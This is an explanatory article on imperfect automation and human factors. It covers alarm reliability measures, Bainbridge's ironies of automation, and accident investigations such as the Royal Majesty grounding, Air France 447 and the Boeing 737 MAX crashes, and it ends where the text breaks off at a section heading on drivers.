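# Imperfect automation: the new accidents it causes and when it still helps

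## What is imperfect automation, and how is its reliability measured?

Imperfect automation is a machine or software that does part of a person's task and is sometimes wrong or meets situations it cannot handle. Nearly all automation in use is imperfect. A smoke alarm goes off over burnt toast, an autopilot hands control back to the crew when a sensor ices up, and software that marks suspected tumours on a scan also marks some healthy tissue and misses some cancers. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have spent decades examining how such systems affect their users. They have found that when automation works most of the time, it changes what people do and leads to accidents that did not happen before, yet people with a fallible alarm often do better than people with no alarm.

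Automation goes wrong when its hardware or software fails. It also goes wrong when people use it in conditions its designers never planned for, or when it works as designed but the user expected something else.

### The stages of automation

*Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024) defines automation broadly, as a system or device that does all or part of a task a person used to do. Researchers mostly classify automation using a scheme from *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000), which divides a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying out the action.

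When a hospital patient has a fever, a bedside monitor records her heart rate, temperature and blood pressure (gathering). Software combines the readings and identifies a probable blood infection (analysis). Another program recommends an antibiotic and a dose (choice), and an infusion pump delivers it (action). The hospital can automate some of these stages and leave the rest to its staff. A doctor might accept the machine's diagnosis and choose the drug herself, or enter her own diagnosis and let the software propose the drug. The degree of automation is how much of the process the machine performs. It rises as the machine takes on later stages, and also as the person has less control within a stage. A pump that starts unless a nurse stops it is more automated than one that waits for her approval.

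A diagnostic aid is automation that assesses the state of the world and leaves the action to a person. Alarms, collision warnings and cancer detectors are all diagnostic aids. Their errors are easier to count than those of automation that chooses or acts, because their output can usually be checked against a fact. For example, a laboratory test can later settle whether a patient has an infection. A recommended treatment depends on that diagnosis and also on a judgement of how harmful needless antibiotics would be compared with an untreated infection. A doctor may accept the diagnosis but reject the recommendation, and a laboratory test cannot settle that disagreement.

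Diagnostic aids make errors because they have to diagnose and predict from uncertain information, as Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) point out in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*. Better engineering reduces this problem but seldom removes it. The problem gets worse the further ahead an aid has to predict. For example, software can forecast where two aircraft will be in two minutes far better than where they will be in twenty.

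### Four outcomes and five measures

An aid that either alerts or stays silent can be right in two ways and wrong in two ways. The names for these four outcomes come from signal detection theory, the mathematics of telling a signal from background noise. The counts below are from a made-up set of 100 cases that Schuler uses, 40 of which are events, such as a fire, a tumour or two aircraft on course to collide.

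| | Event present | Event absent |
|---|---|---|
| **Aid alerts** | Hit: 32 | False alarm: 24 |
| **Aid stays silent** | Miss: 8 | Correct rejection: 36 |

Everything else is a ratio of these four counts. With H for hits, M for misses, FA for false alarms and CR for correct rejections:

| Measure | Formula | In the 100 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | (H + CR) / (H + M + FA + CR) | 68/100 = 68% |
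| Hit rate | H / (H + M) | 32/40 = 80% |
| False-alarm rate | FA / (FA + CR) | 24/60 = 40% |
| Positive predictive value | H / (H + FA) | 32/56 = 57% |
| Negative predictive value | CR / (CR + M) | 36/44 = 82% |

Reliability is the share of all cases in which the aid's judgement is correct. It is the most quoted figure, but it can be badly misleading when events are rare, because most of the aid's correct judgements are then cases where nothing happens and it stays silent. If events make up 5 per cent of cases, an aid that never gives an alert is 95 per cent reliable. Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration, list an experiment whose aid was 95 per cent reliable but caught only 40 per cent of the events.

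The hit rate and the positive predictive value are easy to confuse because both have hits in the numerator. The hit rate is the probability that an event triggers an alert, while the positive predictive value is the probability that an alert signals a real event. The positive predictive value is the one that matters to someone who has just heard an alarm and does not know whether anything is wrong.

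### Sensitivity and the alert threshold

Suppose an aid gives every case a danger score. Dangerous cases tend to score higher than harmless ones, but some harmless cases score higher than some dangerous ones. The designer has to pick a threshold, the score above which the aid will alert. Lowering the threshold turns some misses into hits but unavoidably turns some correct rejections into false alarms.

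Sensitivity is how far apart the two groups of scores lie. The usual measure is d' ("d-prime"), the distance between the two averages in units of the groups' spread (standard deviation). A d' of zero means the aid does no better than chance, and Schuler puts near-perfect performance at about 5. One can calculate it without seeing the scores, as d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve. Unlike the threshold, which can be changed at will, sensitivity improves only with better sensors or algorithms.

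Two aids with the same reliability can be quite different to work with, because one may miss more events while the other gives more false alarms. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007) describes experiments in which student pilots used an alert for approaching aircraft. Each run had 80 aircraft, of which 46 were on a conflicting course. At a neutral threshold, the alert produced 10 misses and 10 false alarms. At a lower threshold, used in a second experiment, it produced 4 misses and 16 false alarms. The hit rate rose from 78 to 91 per cent and the false-alarm rate from 29 to 47 per cent. Sensitivity barely changed (d' was 1.33 at the neutral threshold and works out at about 1.4 at the lower one), and reliability was 75 per cent both times, with 60 correct judgements out of 80.

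### Why rare events make most alerts false

How often an alert is true depends on both the aid and the base rate, which is how common the events are. An aid with a 95 per cent hit rate and a 5 per cent false-alarm rate has a d' of about 3.3, far higher than that of the alert in the pilots' experiment. Its alerts can be compared across two settings of 100,000 cases each, one where 9 per cent of cases are events and one where 1 in 1,000 is.

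| | 9% of cases are events | 1 case in 1,000 is an event |
|---|---|---|
| Events | 9,000 | 100 |
| Hits | 8,550 | 95 |
| Misses | 450 | 5 |
| False alarms | 4,550 | 4,995 |
| Correct rejections | 86,450 | 94,905 |
| Reliability | 95% | 95% |
| Positive predictive value | 65% | 1.9% |
| Negative predictive value | 99.5% | 99.995% |

About two alerts in three are true in the first setting, compared with about one in fifty in the second. The aid is equally reliable in both, but the second setting has many more harmless cases. With 99,900 of them, a 5 per cent false-alarm rate produces 4,995 false alarms, far more than the 95 hits.

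The 9 per cent setting is close to a real experiment. Rein and colleagues list a visual search study by St. John and Manes in which the aid had the same hit and false-alarm rates, and 66 per cent of its alerts were true. Experiments seldom make events much rarer than this, because a participant who sees one event in 1,000 cases provides almost no data. Schuler notes that hazards are usually rare in the real world and that experimenters make them more frequent. In the pilots' experiment, more than half of the aircraft were on a conflicting course. As a result, alarms in experiments have often been right far more frequently than the same alarms would be in service.

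### What counts as a case

The formulas also require a count of correct rejections, which is often impossible to get. A smoke alarm that stays silent through a night without a fire could be credited with one correct rejection or with one for every second. Rein and colleagues had no usable false-alarm rate for 12 of the 34 experimental comparisons they gathered, largely because the original studies had not defined a correct rejection.

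Rein and colleagues found the same problem in a working system, the Conflict Probe. This software warns American air traffic controllers, up to 20 minutes ahead, that two aircraft will come within 5 nautical miles horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically of each other at the same moment. Engineers had tested it on about 17,000 pairs of aircraft from recorded Washington traffic, counting every pair that came within 25 miles and 4,000 feet. At its best settings the probe was 96 per cent reliable, but that figure included credit for not warning about many pairs that were too far apart to concern any controller. When Rein and colleagues gave no credit for correct rejections, the cases where the probe rightly gave no warning, reliability fell to 19 per cent.

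Both figures are calculated correctly, but 96 per cent overstates reliability and 19 per cent understates it. The useful figure lies somewhere between, depending on which pairs a controller would want judged. The positive predictive value is not affected by this problem because its formula leaves out correct rejections. It was about 20 per cent, or four false alarms for every true alert, down from nine before the software was improved.

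### Why designers accept so many false alarms

An alarm that is wrong four times in five is often the result of a deliberate design choice. Wickens and Colcombe explain that designers usually set the alarm threshold low because they assume that a miss is worse than a false alarm, and that false alarms become even more common when the event is rare. Better equipment makes this trade-off easier but doesn't remove it. In *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*, Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997) noted that cheap, reliable radar and accurate detection algorithms were already available for cars, but concluded that practical constraints still made perfect detection hard to achieve.

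The aid in the table gives 4,995 false alarms per 100 events. Its designer could raise the threshold until half of the alerts were true, but the hit rate would then drop to about 50 per cent, assuming that the danger scores of events and non-events follow bell curves of equal width. For every 100 events, the aid would give roughly 50 true alerts and 50 false ones, and it would miss 50 events instead of 5. The low threshold therefore catches 45 more events but produces 4,945 more false alarms, or about 110 for each extra detection. That ratio is acceptable if the event is a mid-air collision and a false alarm takes a controller a few seconds to check, but not if each false alarm leads to an unnecessary operation.

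This calculation gives every false alarm the same weight and leaves out how thousands of them affect the people who hear them. Controllers generally thought that the Conflict Probe gave an unacceptable number of false or nuisance alerts, and experiments have since measured how people's behaviour changes when such alerts are frequent.

### What people do with alerts and with silence

Compliance is acting on an automated aid's alert, and reliance is treating the absence of an alert as a sign that nothing is wrong. Drnec, Marathe and colleagues (2016), in *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience*, prefer these terms to "trust" because an observer can record both behaviors, whereas people sometimes report high trust in a machine and then switch to manual control.

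The appropriate level of compliance depends on the positive predictive value, and the appropriate level of reliance depends on the negative predictive value. These can differ widely in a single aid. When one case in 1,000 is an event, 98 out of 100 alerts from the aid in the table are wrong, while its silence is wrong about once in 19,000 cases. A sensible user would check its alerts before taking drastic action and would rarely question its silence.

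Complacency means checking automation less often than its reliability warrants, so identifying it requires some idea of how much checking is warranted. An operator who rarely looks at the gauges behind a nearly perfect aid may be complacent or may be using her attention well, and her missing the one failure is not enough to tell which.

Automation bias is following wrong automated advice, or missing a problem because the automation failed to flag it. A radiologist shows this bias if he calls a healthy patient back because the software marked her scan, or if he misses a visible tumour because the software didn't mark it. Complacency overlaps with the second error, since he probably looked less hard at the unmarked scan. Drnec and colleagues write that complacency and automation bias both result in a lack of monitoring, and suggest that the bias may arise because accepting the machine's answer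 takes less effort than working one out.

Situation awareness is a person's knowledge of what the system is doing and what will happen next. For a pilot, this includes knowing the aircraft's altitude, the autopilot's mode and what the autopilot will do at the next turn. Pilots pick up much of this information by flying by hand, but have to look for it when they are watching the autopilot.

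## Why would automation create accidents that did not happen before?

A pilot who watches an autopilot has one main duty left, which is to take over when the autopilot cannot handle a situation. The best-known argument that this arrangement leads to new accidents is in *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper on industrial process control. By an irony, Bainbridge meant an outcome directly opposite to the one people would expect. Engineers automate a plant partly to depend less on its operators, but she argued that the more advanced the control system is, the more may depend on what the operators do.

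### The argument in steps

Her argument can be set out as five premises and a conclusion:

1. Designers cannot foresee every situation in which their machine will have to work.
2. They leave to a person whatever they could not work out how to automate.
3. While the machine works, that person monitors it and no longer does the task.
4. Monitoring a process gives a person less practice than controlling it, and less knowledge of its current state.
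5. People usually have to take over when something has already gone wrong.
6. The person therefore takes over at the hardest moment, with the least information and practice.

Designers can foresee less when the surroundings are less controlled. A lift runs in a closed shaft and opens its doors at a fixed number of floors, so its designers can list nearly everything that will happen to it. Designers of self-driving cars cannot make such a list for street traffic and have to rely on imagined scenarios, as van Paassen, Landman and colleagues (2024) point out in *Framing Automation and Human Error*.

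The tasks that automation leaves to people may not form a sensible job. A plant may run and shut down automatically while its staff handle start-up and anything abnormal. Bainbridge believed that designers who saw operators as unreliable and tried to remove them gave little thought to helping them with the remaining tasks.

Operators lose manual skill first when they stop practising, so an expert who has spent years monitoring an automated plant may control it like a novice. When an experienced operator moves a process to a new setting, such as a higher temperature, he makes few adjustments and the process gets there quickly and smoothly, whereas a novice makes it swing above and below the target. If the temperature swings, the out-of-practice expert cannot easily tell whether the plant is faulty or he has misjudged his correction. Operators also forget how the plant behaves, because people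 best remember what they use often. Bainbridge mentioned a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would never acquire.

Situation awareness also takes time to build. Operators of manually controlled plants would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who must immediately take over from an automatic controller has to act without that preparation.

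Even a diligent operator can miss trouble developing in an automated plant. Experiments on vigilance found that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. The plant therefore needs an alarm, and somebody has to notice if the alarm fails. Making operators write down the readings does not solve this, since people can copy numbers without taking them in. Operators also cannot check a computer's decisions one by one if managers installed it because it decides faster and better than they do. They can only judge whether its decisions look broadly acceptable, and Bainbridge concluded that the human monitor "has been given an impossible task".

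Three years before Bainbridge's paper, Wiener and Curry (1980) raised many of the same concerns about airliners in a NASA report, *Flight-Deck Automation*. They disputed the assumption that automation can eliminate human error, and asked whether cockpits were already too automated. They worked mainly from accident and incident reports, whereas Bainbridge started from the psychology of skill and memory. Strauch, in a 2017 tribute to Bainbridge also titled *Ironies of Automation*, notes that the NASA report mixed broad worries with specific ones, such as crews entering the wrong data or responding to false alarms. The NASA report had little evidence on loss of skill. Trainers had noticed that co-pilots from highly automated jets flew less well by hand, but no accident report had yet listed this as a contributing factor.

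Wiener and Curry also distinguished automating control, as an autopilot does, from automating monitoring, as an alarm does. With an autopilot the pilot monitors the machine, whereas an alarm monitors the pilot. The six steps apply mainly to automated control. A pilot who flies by hand with a terrain warning switched on still practises flying and knows where the aircraft is, although he may look out for mountains less carefully. This is one reason to expect a fallible diagnostic aid to do less damage than a fallible autopilot.

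### Six routes to a new accident

Because taking over is difficult, people fail to correct a machine that goes wrong. Machines can go wrong in several ways, and some of these cause harm before anyone can take over.

Designers make mistakes, and automation builds those mistakes into equipment. A design error can recur on every aircraft of that type whenever the same conditions arise, whereas a pilot's slip affects one flight. Bainbridge thought designers' errors could be a major source of operating problems, but people who had collected figures were reluctant to publish them, partly because the origin of an error is often disputed. Van Paassen and colleagues give a small example from the Boeing 737 MAX, whose designers had apparently fitted a device that opened the cockpit door automatically if the cabin lost pressure. When a panel blew out in flight, the cockpit door slammed into a lavatory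 door and blocked it.

Automation can also cause an accident when it works as designed but responds to a false reading. Wiener and Curry describe a twin-engine aircraft with a device that detected a loss of engine power and turned the propeller blades edge-on to the wind. Designers had added it to stop crews from shutting down the wrong engine. A broken hose in the sensing mechanism triggered it on a healthy engine, and the crew then shut down the other engine and crashed. Crews had shut down the wrong engine before, but without the device this crew would have had no reason to shut down either one. False alarms can cause accidents too. Another crew abandoned a take-off because of a false stall warning, too late to stop on the runway.

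One bad reading is less likely to mislead a person than an automated system, because a person can compare it with other things they know. Before each of the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, a faulty sensor indicated that the nose was dangerously high while the aircraft was accelerating and climbing normally. Van Paassen and colleagues argue that a person who saw that signal and knew how aircraft fly would have concluded that the sensor had failed. The software checked only that the reading was high, the autopilot was off and the wing flaps were retracted, and then pushed the nose down.

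Automation can hide a failure while it gets worse. Suppose a tank springs a slow leak and an automatic valve keeps the level steady by letting in more liquid. The level gauge looks normal until the valve is fully open, by which time the leak may be too large to control. An operator working the valve by hand would have noticed that he kept having to open it further. Bainbridge wrote that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure in this way, and recommended that automatic systems fail obviously. Autopilots of the period often failed quietly. They could disconnect so gently that the crew noticed only when the aircraft was far off course, and one airliner lost 30,000 feet before its crew recovered.

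Accidents can also happen when pilots are confused about the active mode, the setting that determines what the automation is currently trying to achieve. An autopilot has many modes and often switches between them automatically, under complicated conditions that the crew cannot easily observe. A pilot who is wrong about the mode may make an input that would be correct in another mode, or wait for a manoeuvre that will never come. The crew and the automation can work against each other, as they did before a 1994 crash at Nagoya in Japan. The US Federal Aviation Administration reported in *The Interfaces Between Flightcrews and Modern Flight Deck Systems* (1996) that breakdowns between crews and automation were not confined to one aircraft type, manufacturer, airline or region.

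Handover can also be abrupt. An automatic controller that has been compensating for a fault may reach its limit and disconnect, leaving a person to control the process and discover the fault at the same time. Changing from monitoring to controlling takes time even when operators choose the moment. A person may be able to work out what is happening if the process can run safely for several minutes. Bainbridge concluded that a process that will fail within seconds needs a reliable automatic response, and that nobody should build the plant if such a response is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

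Accidents can happen even when each part works to its specification. Hospitals combine monitoring devices from different makers. Each device may meet its own standard, but the combined alarms can exhaust the staff's attention and contribute to medical errors. Chiou (2024), in *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, uses this case to ask whether "automation failure" is the right name for such events. Strauch recounts that the sociologist Charles Perrow explained the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in a similar way. The plant was so complex that operators did not know all the ways its parts could affect one another, and the parts were so closely linked that a small fault could spread.

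Interaction also makes a single broken part harder to deal with. On the 737 MAX, one sensor fed the automatic nose-down control, the stall warning and the corrections to the captain's speed and altitude displays. Boeing had expected pilots to recognise a failure of the nose-down control and follow a known checklist. But by the time the control failed, the pilots were already busy with several other alarms and conflicting instrument readings caused by the same faulty sensor.

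### Classifying the failures

Because of these routes, experimenters who test how people respond to failures have to decide which kind to present. Skraaning and Jamieson (2024) proposed three categories in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (*Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*).

| Category | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Elementary failure | A single part or function of the automation fails | An autopilot loses electrical power |
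| Systemic failure | Equipment, logic or functions interact badly, even if the automation works as designed | Automatic controls respond to a faulty sensor |
| Breakdown of human-automation interaction | The design does not fit the abilities or expectations of its users | An autopilot changes mode and the crew does not notice |

They wanted a definition of automation failure that covered more than faults in the automation itself, so that it would include crashes in which the software ran correctly on false data. But a definition that covered every misconception people have about automation would be too broad to guide an experiment. They put human and organisational slips, such as inadequate training, in a separate group from the problems that automation induces.

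The journal published fifteen commentaries on the proposal. In *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems*, Cooke endorsed the systemic category but questioned the separate group for human slips. She argued that people's mistaken ideas about a machine may come from its design, or from training that has not kept up with software updates. Van Paassen and colleagues offered four classes of their own, based on how failures arise rather than on their visible symptoms: basic hardware failures, failures caused by the design, failures of coordination with people, and systemic failures in which several automated functions interfere with one another.

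Chiou was more concerned with blame. After an accident, the label "automation failure" leads investigators to look at the technology, and "human performance challenges" leads them to look at the operator, but neither leads them to ask whether the company or its regulator ignored a known hazard. She also found the categories hard to separate. An operator may misunderstand a machine because the training was poor, because the interface was poor, or because nobody had studied the job and the training was too short as a result. She suggested replacing the columns with labels that can overlap, so that the people responsible for each part of the problem would have to solve it together. She thought this version of the list could help people who test new systems.

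Mica Endsley, a leading researcher on situation awareness, wrote in the same journal that the scheme mixed causes with effects. For example, it classed accidentally switching automation off as a human slip, although a bad interface can also cause this. She objected that the scheme put too much blame on operators and gave designers no account of the barriers that might have prevented an accident. She also saw no evidence that people respond differently to the different kinds of failure.

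Mumaw (2024), in *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures*, thought that human-factors specialists should focus on what the machine shows its users. In his view, a cockpit should show the crew what the automation is doing, what target it is pursuing, its limits and whether it is nearing them, whether its data are valid, and how to intervene. This applies both when the automation breaks and when it works as designed but still endangers the aircraft.

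Skraaning and Jamieson replied in the same journal that many critics wanted a tool for a different purpose. They had set out to help experimenters choose realistic failures, not to model causes, apportion blame or guide design. They pointed out that their list of human slips already named poor usability, inadequate training and excessive workload, but they reworded parts of it to avoid misplaced blame. They accepted that they had no evidence of distinct effects on people and described simulator studies under way to look for them. They disagreed with Mumaw, arguing that researchers should identify the recurring mechanisms before deciding how to prevent them.

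The reply is persuasive about choosing experiments. One commentary had sorted 93 studies of automated driving into the categories and found only two that used a systemic failure, so experimenters had barely studied a major cause of real accidents. Endsley's point about evidence still matters for using the categories in training or design. If crews respond the same way to a broken autopilot and to a working one with bad data, the distinction will not help to train them. Mumaw's programme is also limited, because a display can warn that data are invalid only if something has checked them, which usually requires a second sensor or a comparison with the rest of the aircraft's behaviour.

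### Does the argument show that total harm rises?

The argument gives good reason to expect new kinds of accident wherever automation controls a process in surroundings its designers cannot fully predict. It does not show that accidents become more frequent overall, because it leaves out the accidents that automation prevents.

Suppose that crews flying by hand have 10 accidents per million flights, and that automation prevents 8 of them. Suppose also that the automation fails on 100 flights per million in a way that will cause an accident unless the crew recovers. The total number of accidents then depends on how often crews fail to recover.

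| Accidents per million flights | Flown by hand | Automated, 3% of failures not recovered | Automated, 10% of failures not recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old kinds | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| New kinds | 0 | 3 | 10 |
| Total | 10 | 5 | 12 |

Automation causes new accidents in both cases, but it halves the total in one and raises it in the other. It breaks even when crews fail to recover from 8 per cent of dangerous failures. If better engineering cut those failures from 100 to 10 per million flights, the break-even point would rise to 80 per cent, so automation could still save lives despite a severe loss of skill. Bainbridge gave reasons to think that people recover less often when failures are rare, but did not estimate whether this outweighs the reduction in failures.

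Wiener and Curry suspected that moderately reliable equipment might be the most dangerous. People expect very unreliable equipment to fail and become good at dealing with it, while very reliable equipment seldom fails. Equipment in between may seem dependable but still fail often enough to catch them unprepared. Bainbridge worried more about the most successful systems, which might need the greatest investment in training because their operators intervene so rarely. The two views are compatible, since people could respond worst when an excellent system fails and still come to less harm overall because it fails so seldom.

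Both papers contain evidence that automation can help. Bainbridge cited work in which people controlled a single simple process better by hand, but did better with an autopilot in a busier cockpit simulator. In another study, pilots dealing with an aircraft emergency reported planning more thoroughly with the autopilot on, perhaps because it freed them to think. Wiener and Curry credited the ground proximity warning, an alarm for aircraft about to hit terrain, with a dramatic fall in such accidents after the US Congress mandated it in 1974. Pilots complained about its frequent false alarms. Wiener and Curry thought these could be dangerous, but still judged the system very favourably on balance. Their before-and-after comparison cannot separate the alarm's effect from that of other changes in flying, and they acknowledged that nobody could know how many aircraft it had saved.

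Accident reports cannot show whether automation prevents more accidents than it causes, because a prevented accident leaves no report. The most direct evidence would be a comparison of accident rates with and without the automation, for similar operators doing similar work. It should count deaths and injuries as well as crashes. Researchers would also need to check whether automation had changed the work. For example, an airline that buys automatic landing equipment may start landing in fog it once avoided, and so lose some of the safety it gained.

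Where such comparisons are impossible, investigators would need the quantities in the example to make an estimate. They would need to know how often situations arise that the automation cannot handle, including the many that crews correct without reporting. They would also need to know how often people recover when they have to take over from the automation, compared with people who face the same emergency while already in manual control.

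## What do accident investigations show?

Investigators can reconstruct an accident from flight recorders, logs and interviews, often to the second. Some of the best-documented accidents involving automation happened to a cruise ship, four airliners and three cars. The ship and airliner accidents began with a small fault, such as a loose cable or a blocked tube, that did not by itself endanger anyone.

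### Faults whose effects the crew missed

The passenger ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston on 9 June 1995. About an hour into the voyage, the cable to its GPS antenna came loose. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its last known position, heading and speed. This method does not account for wind and current, so the error grew for more than 33 hours. The ship then ran onto a shoal near Nantucket Island, about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. None of the 1,509 people on board was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

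According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the receiver chirped for one second, like a wristwatch alarm, and showed the letters SOL and DR on a small screen in the chart room, behind the main console. It also marked its data as invalid, but the autopilot's makers had not programmed it to check for that mark. The autopilot kept steering by the estimated positions, and its map showed the ship on course.

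The autopilot had an alarm for bad position data, which sounded if the receiver's position differed by more than 200 metres from the one the autopilot calculated by dead reckoning. Once the receiver was also using dead reckoning, with the same compass and speed readings, the two positions were almost identical even though both were wrong, so the alarm did not sound.

The officers plotted the ship's position every hour, as the master required, but they took the positions from the GPS receiver, so the plots could not reveal its error. They treated a second system, which used radio stations on land, as a backup, and it showed the correct position when the ship grounded. The NTSB thought the officers were relying on the alarm instead of checking the receiver's status. Wiener and Curry had warned in 1980 that crews might come to use a backup warning as their main source of information.

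On the last evening the officers had several more chances to notice the error:

- At about 6:45 pm the chief officer saw a buoy on the radar where he expected the one that marked the entrance to the shipping lane. Glare from the setting sun kept him from identifying it by eye, and it was probably another buoy, which marked a wreck.
- From about 8:30 pm lookouts reported a yellow light and then several high red lights, which ships in the lane do not normally see. The second officer acknowledged the reports but did nothing.
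- The master twice asked the second officer whether he had seen the next buoy. He said yes although he had not, because the GPS showed the ship on track.
- Shortly after 10:10 pm a lookout reported blue and white water ahead. The second officer again took no action, and the ship grounded at 10:25 pm.

A depth alarm could have warned him perhaps 40 minutes before the grounding, but somebody had left it on the harbour setting of zero.

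The NTSB found that the probable causes were the officers' overreliance on the automation, the company's failure to train them to use it, flaws in the bridge system and its procedures, and the second officer's failure to act on the cues.

Ships could run aground in this area without any of this equipment. Professional Mariner's *Automated out of the loop and onto a shoal, Part II* notes that the Royal Majesty passed very close to where the Argo Merchant had grounded and broken up 19 years earlier. The article criticises the NTSB for concentrating on automation and neglecting basic seamanship. Ordinary seamanship would have saved the ship, but the automation helps to explain why the officers neglected it. The GPS had been dependable for three and a half years, and the NTSB thought the officers may have decided that they no longer needed a second source of position information. The automation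 also hid a failure while it got worse, whereas a navigator who had chosen to work by dead reckoning would have known that his position was an estimate.

The pilots of Turkish Airlines flight 1951 could see a faulty reading but did not know what it would affect. As their Boeing 737-800 approached Amsterdam on 25 February 2009, its left radio altimeter, which measures height above the ground, showed −8 feet. According to the Dutch Safety Board's *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol Airport, 25 February 2009* (2010), the autothrottle, which controls engine power, was using that altimeter and cut the engines to idle, as it normally does just before touchdown. The autopilot was using the right altimeter, which worked, and kept the aircraft on the descent path by raising the nose as the speed fell.

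The only immediate sign of the change was the word RETARD on the pilots' displays, which also appears in an ordinary descent. Air traffic control had lined the aircraft up close to the runway and above the usual descent path, so the crew had to descend and slow down together and expected the engines to idle. Dekker (2009), in *Report of the Flight Crew Human Factors Investigation*, a study for the Board, calculated that the automation did what they expected for 70 seconds. After that, they had to notice, while going through the landing checklist, that the engines had not powered up again to hold the landing speed.

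The speed dropped below the selected 144 knots at a height of 750 feet. At 460 feet the control column began to shake, warning that the aircraft was about to stall, meaning its wings would no longer produce enough lift to keep it flying. The first officer pushed the throttle levers forward. The captain then took over, and the autothrottle, which was still on, pulled the levers back. Nine seconds after the warning began, the levers went fully forward, but the aircraft had already stalled and was too low to recover. Nine of the 135 people on board died, including all three pilots.

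The Board concluded that the false reading made the autothrottle cut power too soon. It also found that the crew failed to monitor the speed and nose angle and did not carry out the stall recovery correctly. It held that they should have abandoned the approach at 1,000 feet because they had not finished preparing to land. Dekker gave more weight to the manuals and training, which did not explain that the autothrottle always took its height from the left altimeter. The crew had selected the right-hand autopilot and had reason to believe this protected them from the fault. After the accident, Boeing advised crews to watch the automation more closely and intervene earlier. Dekker objected that, even with this advice, a single faulty altimeter could still cause a crash.

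The accident arose from a false height reading and from confusion about the automation's mode. Pilots can also let the speed fall too low when they control the engines themselves, but the false reading would not have moved a throttle under manual control. Similar confusion about the automation contributed to the crash of an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 at San Francisco in 2013. The NTSB found that a pilot had unintentionally switched off the automatic speed control and that the crew did not monitor the speed adequately (reproduced in Gawron, 2019, *Automation in Aviation*). It also said that Boeing's documentation and the airline's training had not described the system well enough.

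### A sudden handover

Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330, was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on 1 June 2009 with 228 people on board. At 35,000 feet over the Atlantic, ice crystals probably blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. The speed readings no longer agreed, so the autopilot and the automatic engine control switched off, and the flight-control software changed to a mode without its usual protection against stalling. The captain was resting, and the two co-pilots had not been trained to fly by hand or use the procedure for unreliable airspeed at high altitude.

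France's air accident investigators, the BEA, set out the sequence in their final report in 2012.

| Time since the autopilot switched off | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | One co-pilot takes the controls and raises the nose; the stall warning sounds twice, briefly |
| 11 seconds | The other co-pilot says that they have lost the speeds |
| 31 seconds | The speed on the left-hand display is correct again |
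| 46 seconds | The stall warning returns and sounds for 54 seconds; the first co-pilot keeps raising the nose |
| 1 minute 37 seconds | The captain comes back; the aircraft is soon falling at about 10,000 feet a minute |
| 4 minutes 23 seconds | The aircraft hits the sea |

The cockpit display listed many consequences of the fault but did not show that the speed readings disagreed. The stall warning was also misleading. When the measured speed fell below 60 knots, the software rejected the data the warning relied on, so the warning stopped although the aircraft was deep in a stall. Lowering the nose, which was the correct response, made the data valid again and restarted the warning. At least twice the co-pilot responded by raising the nose, which silenced it. Guidance bars on his display also disappeared and reappeared, and may have led him to think his actions were right.

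The BEA found that the crew did not connect the loss of speed readings with the procedure for it, destabilised the aircraft with unsuitable control movements, and never recognised the stall. It attributed this to factors including gaps in training, the crew's surprise, the lack of a clear message about the airspeed, and a reporting system that had not revealed how often other crews failed to apply the procedure.

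False speed readings can also mislead the crew of a much simpler aircraft. In 1974 ice blocked the airspeed tubes of a Boeing 727 over New York State. Its crew believed they were flying too fast, raised the nose and stalled. The Air France crew might therefore have crashed without an autopilot, but the automation made recovery harder. Control passed abruptly to pilots who had little experience of how the aircraft handled at cruising height, because they no longer flew it by hand there. On a conventional aircraft, a pilot has to keep pulling the nose up as a stall approaches. The A330 in its reduced mode could slow to a stall without that cue.

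### Software that acted on one bad sensor

In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, a false sensor reading caused software called MCAS to push the nose down. MCAS did not appear in the manuals available to the first crew. If the pilots corrected its action and the false reading continued, it pushed the nose down again five seconds later. Other alarms went off, but no message showed the pilots that the software was moving the tail.

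Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. The captain used the switches on his control column more than 20 times to counter software that was pushing the nose down. He then handed over to the first officer, whose corrections were too small, and the aircraft dived. Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee listed nine contributing factors in 2019. They included Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would respond, the software's use of a single sensor, a badly calibrated replacement for that sensor, and the lack of information about the software in the manuals.

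Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people. After the first accident, Boeing had told pilots to cut the power to the motor that the software used. The crew did so, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the control wheel by hand. When the power came back on, the software pushed the nose down again. Ethiopian investigators blamed the software in their final report in 2022. The NTSB agreed that the software had helped cause the crash, but objected that the investigators had paid too little attention to the crew, who had left the engines at take-off power.

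On an older 737, the same sensor fault could have set off a false stall warning, but there would have been no MCAS to move the tail. These two crashes therefore depended on the automation more clearly than the others did. But other pilots had the same problem on the same aircraft the evening before the Lion Air crash and landed safely in Jakarta. They had a third pilot travelling in the cockpit, and they cut the power to the motor that moved the tail.

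### Drivers who watch a car drive

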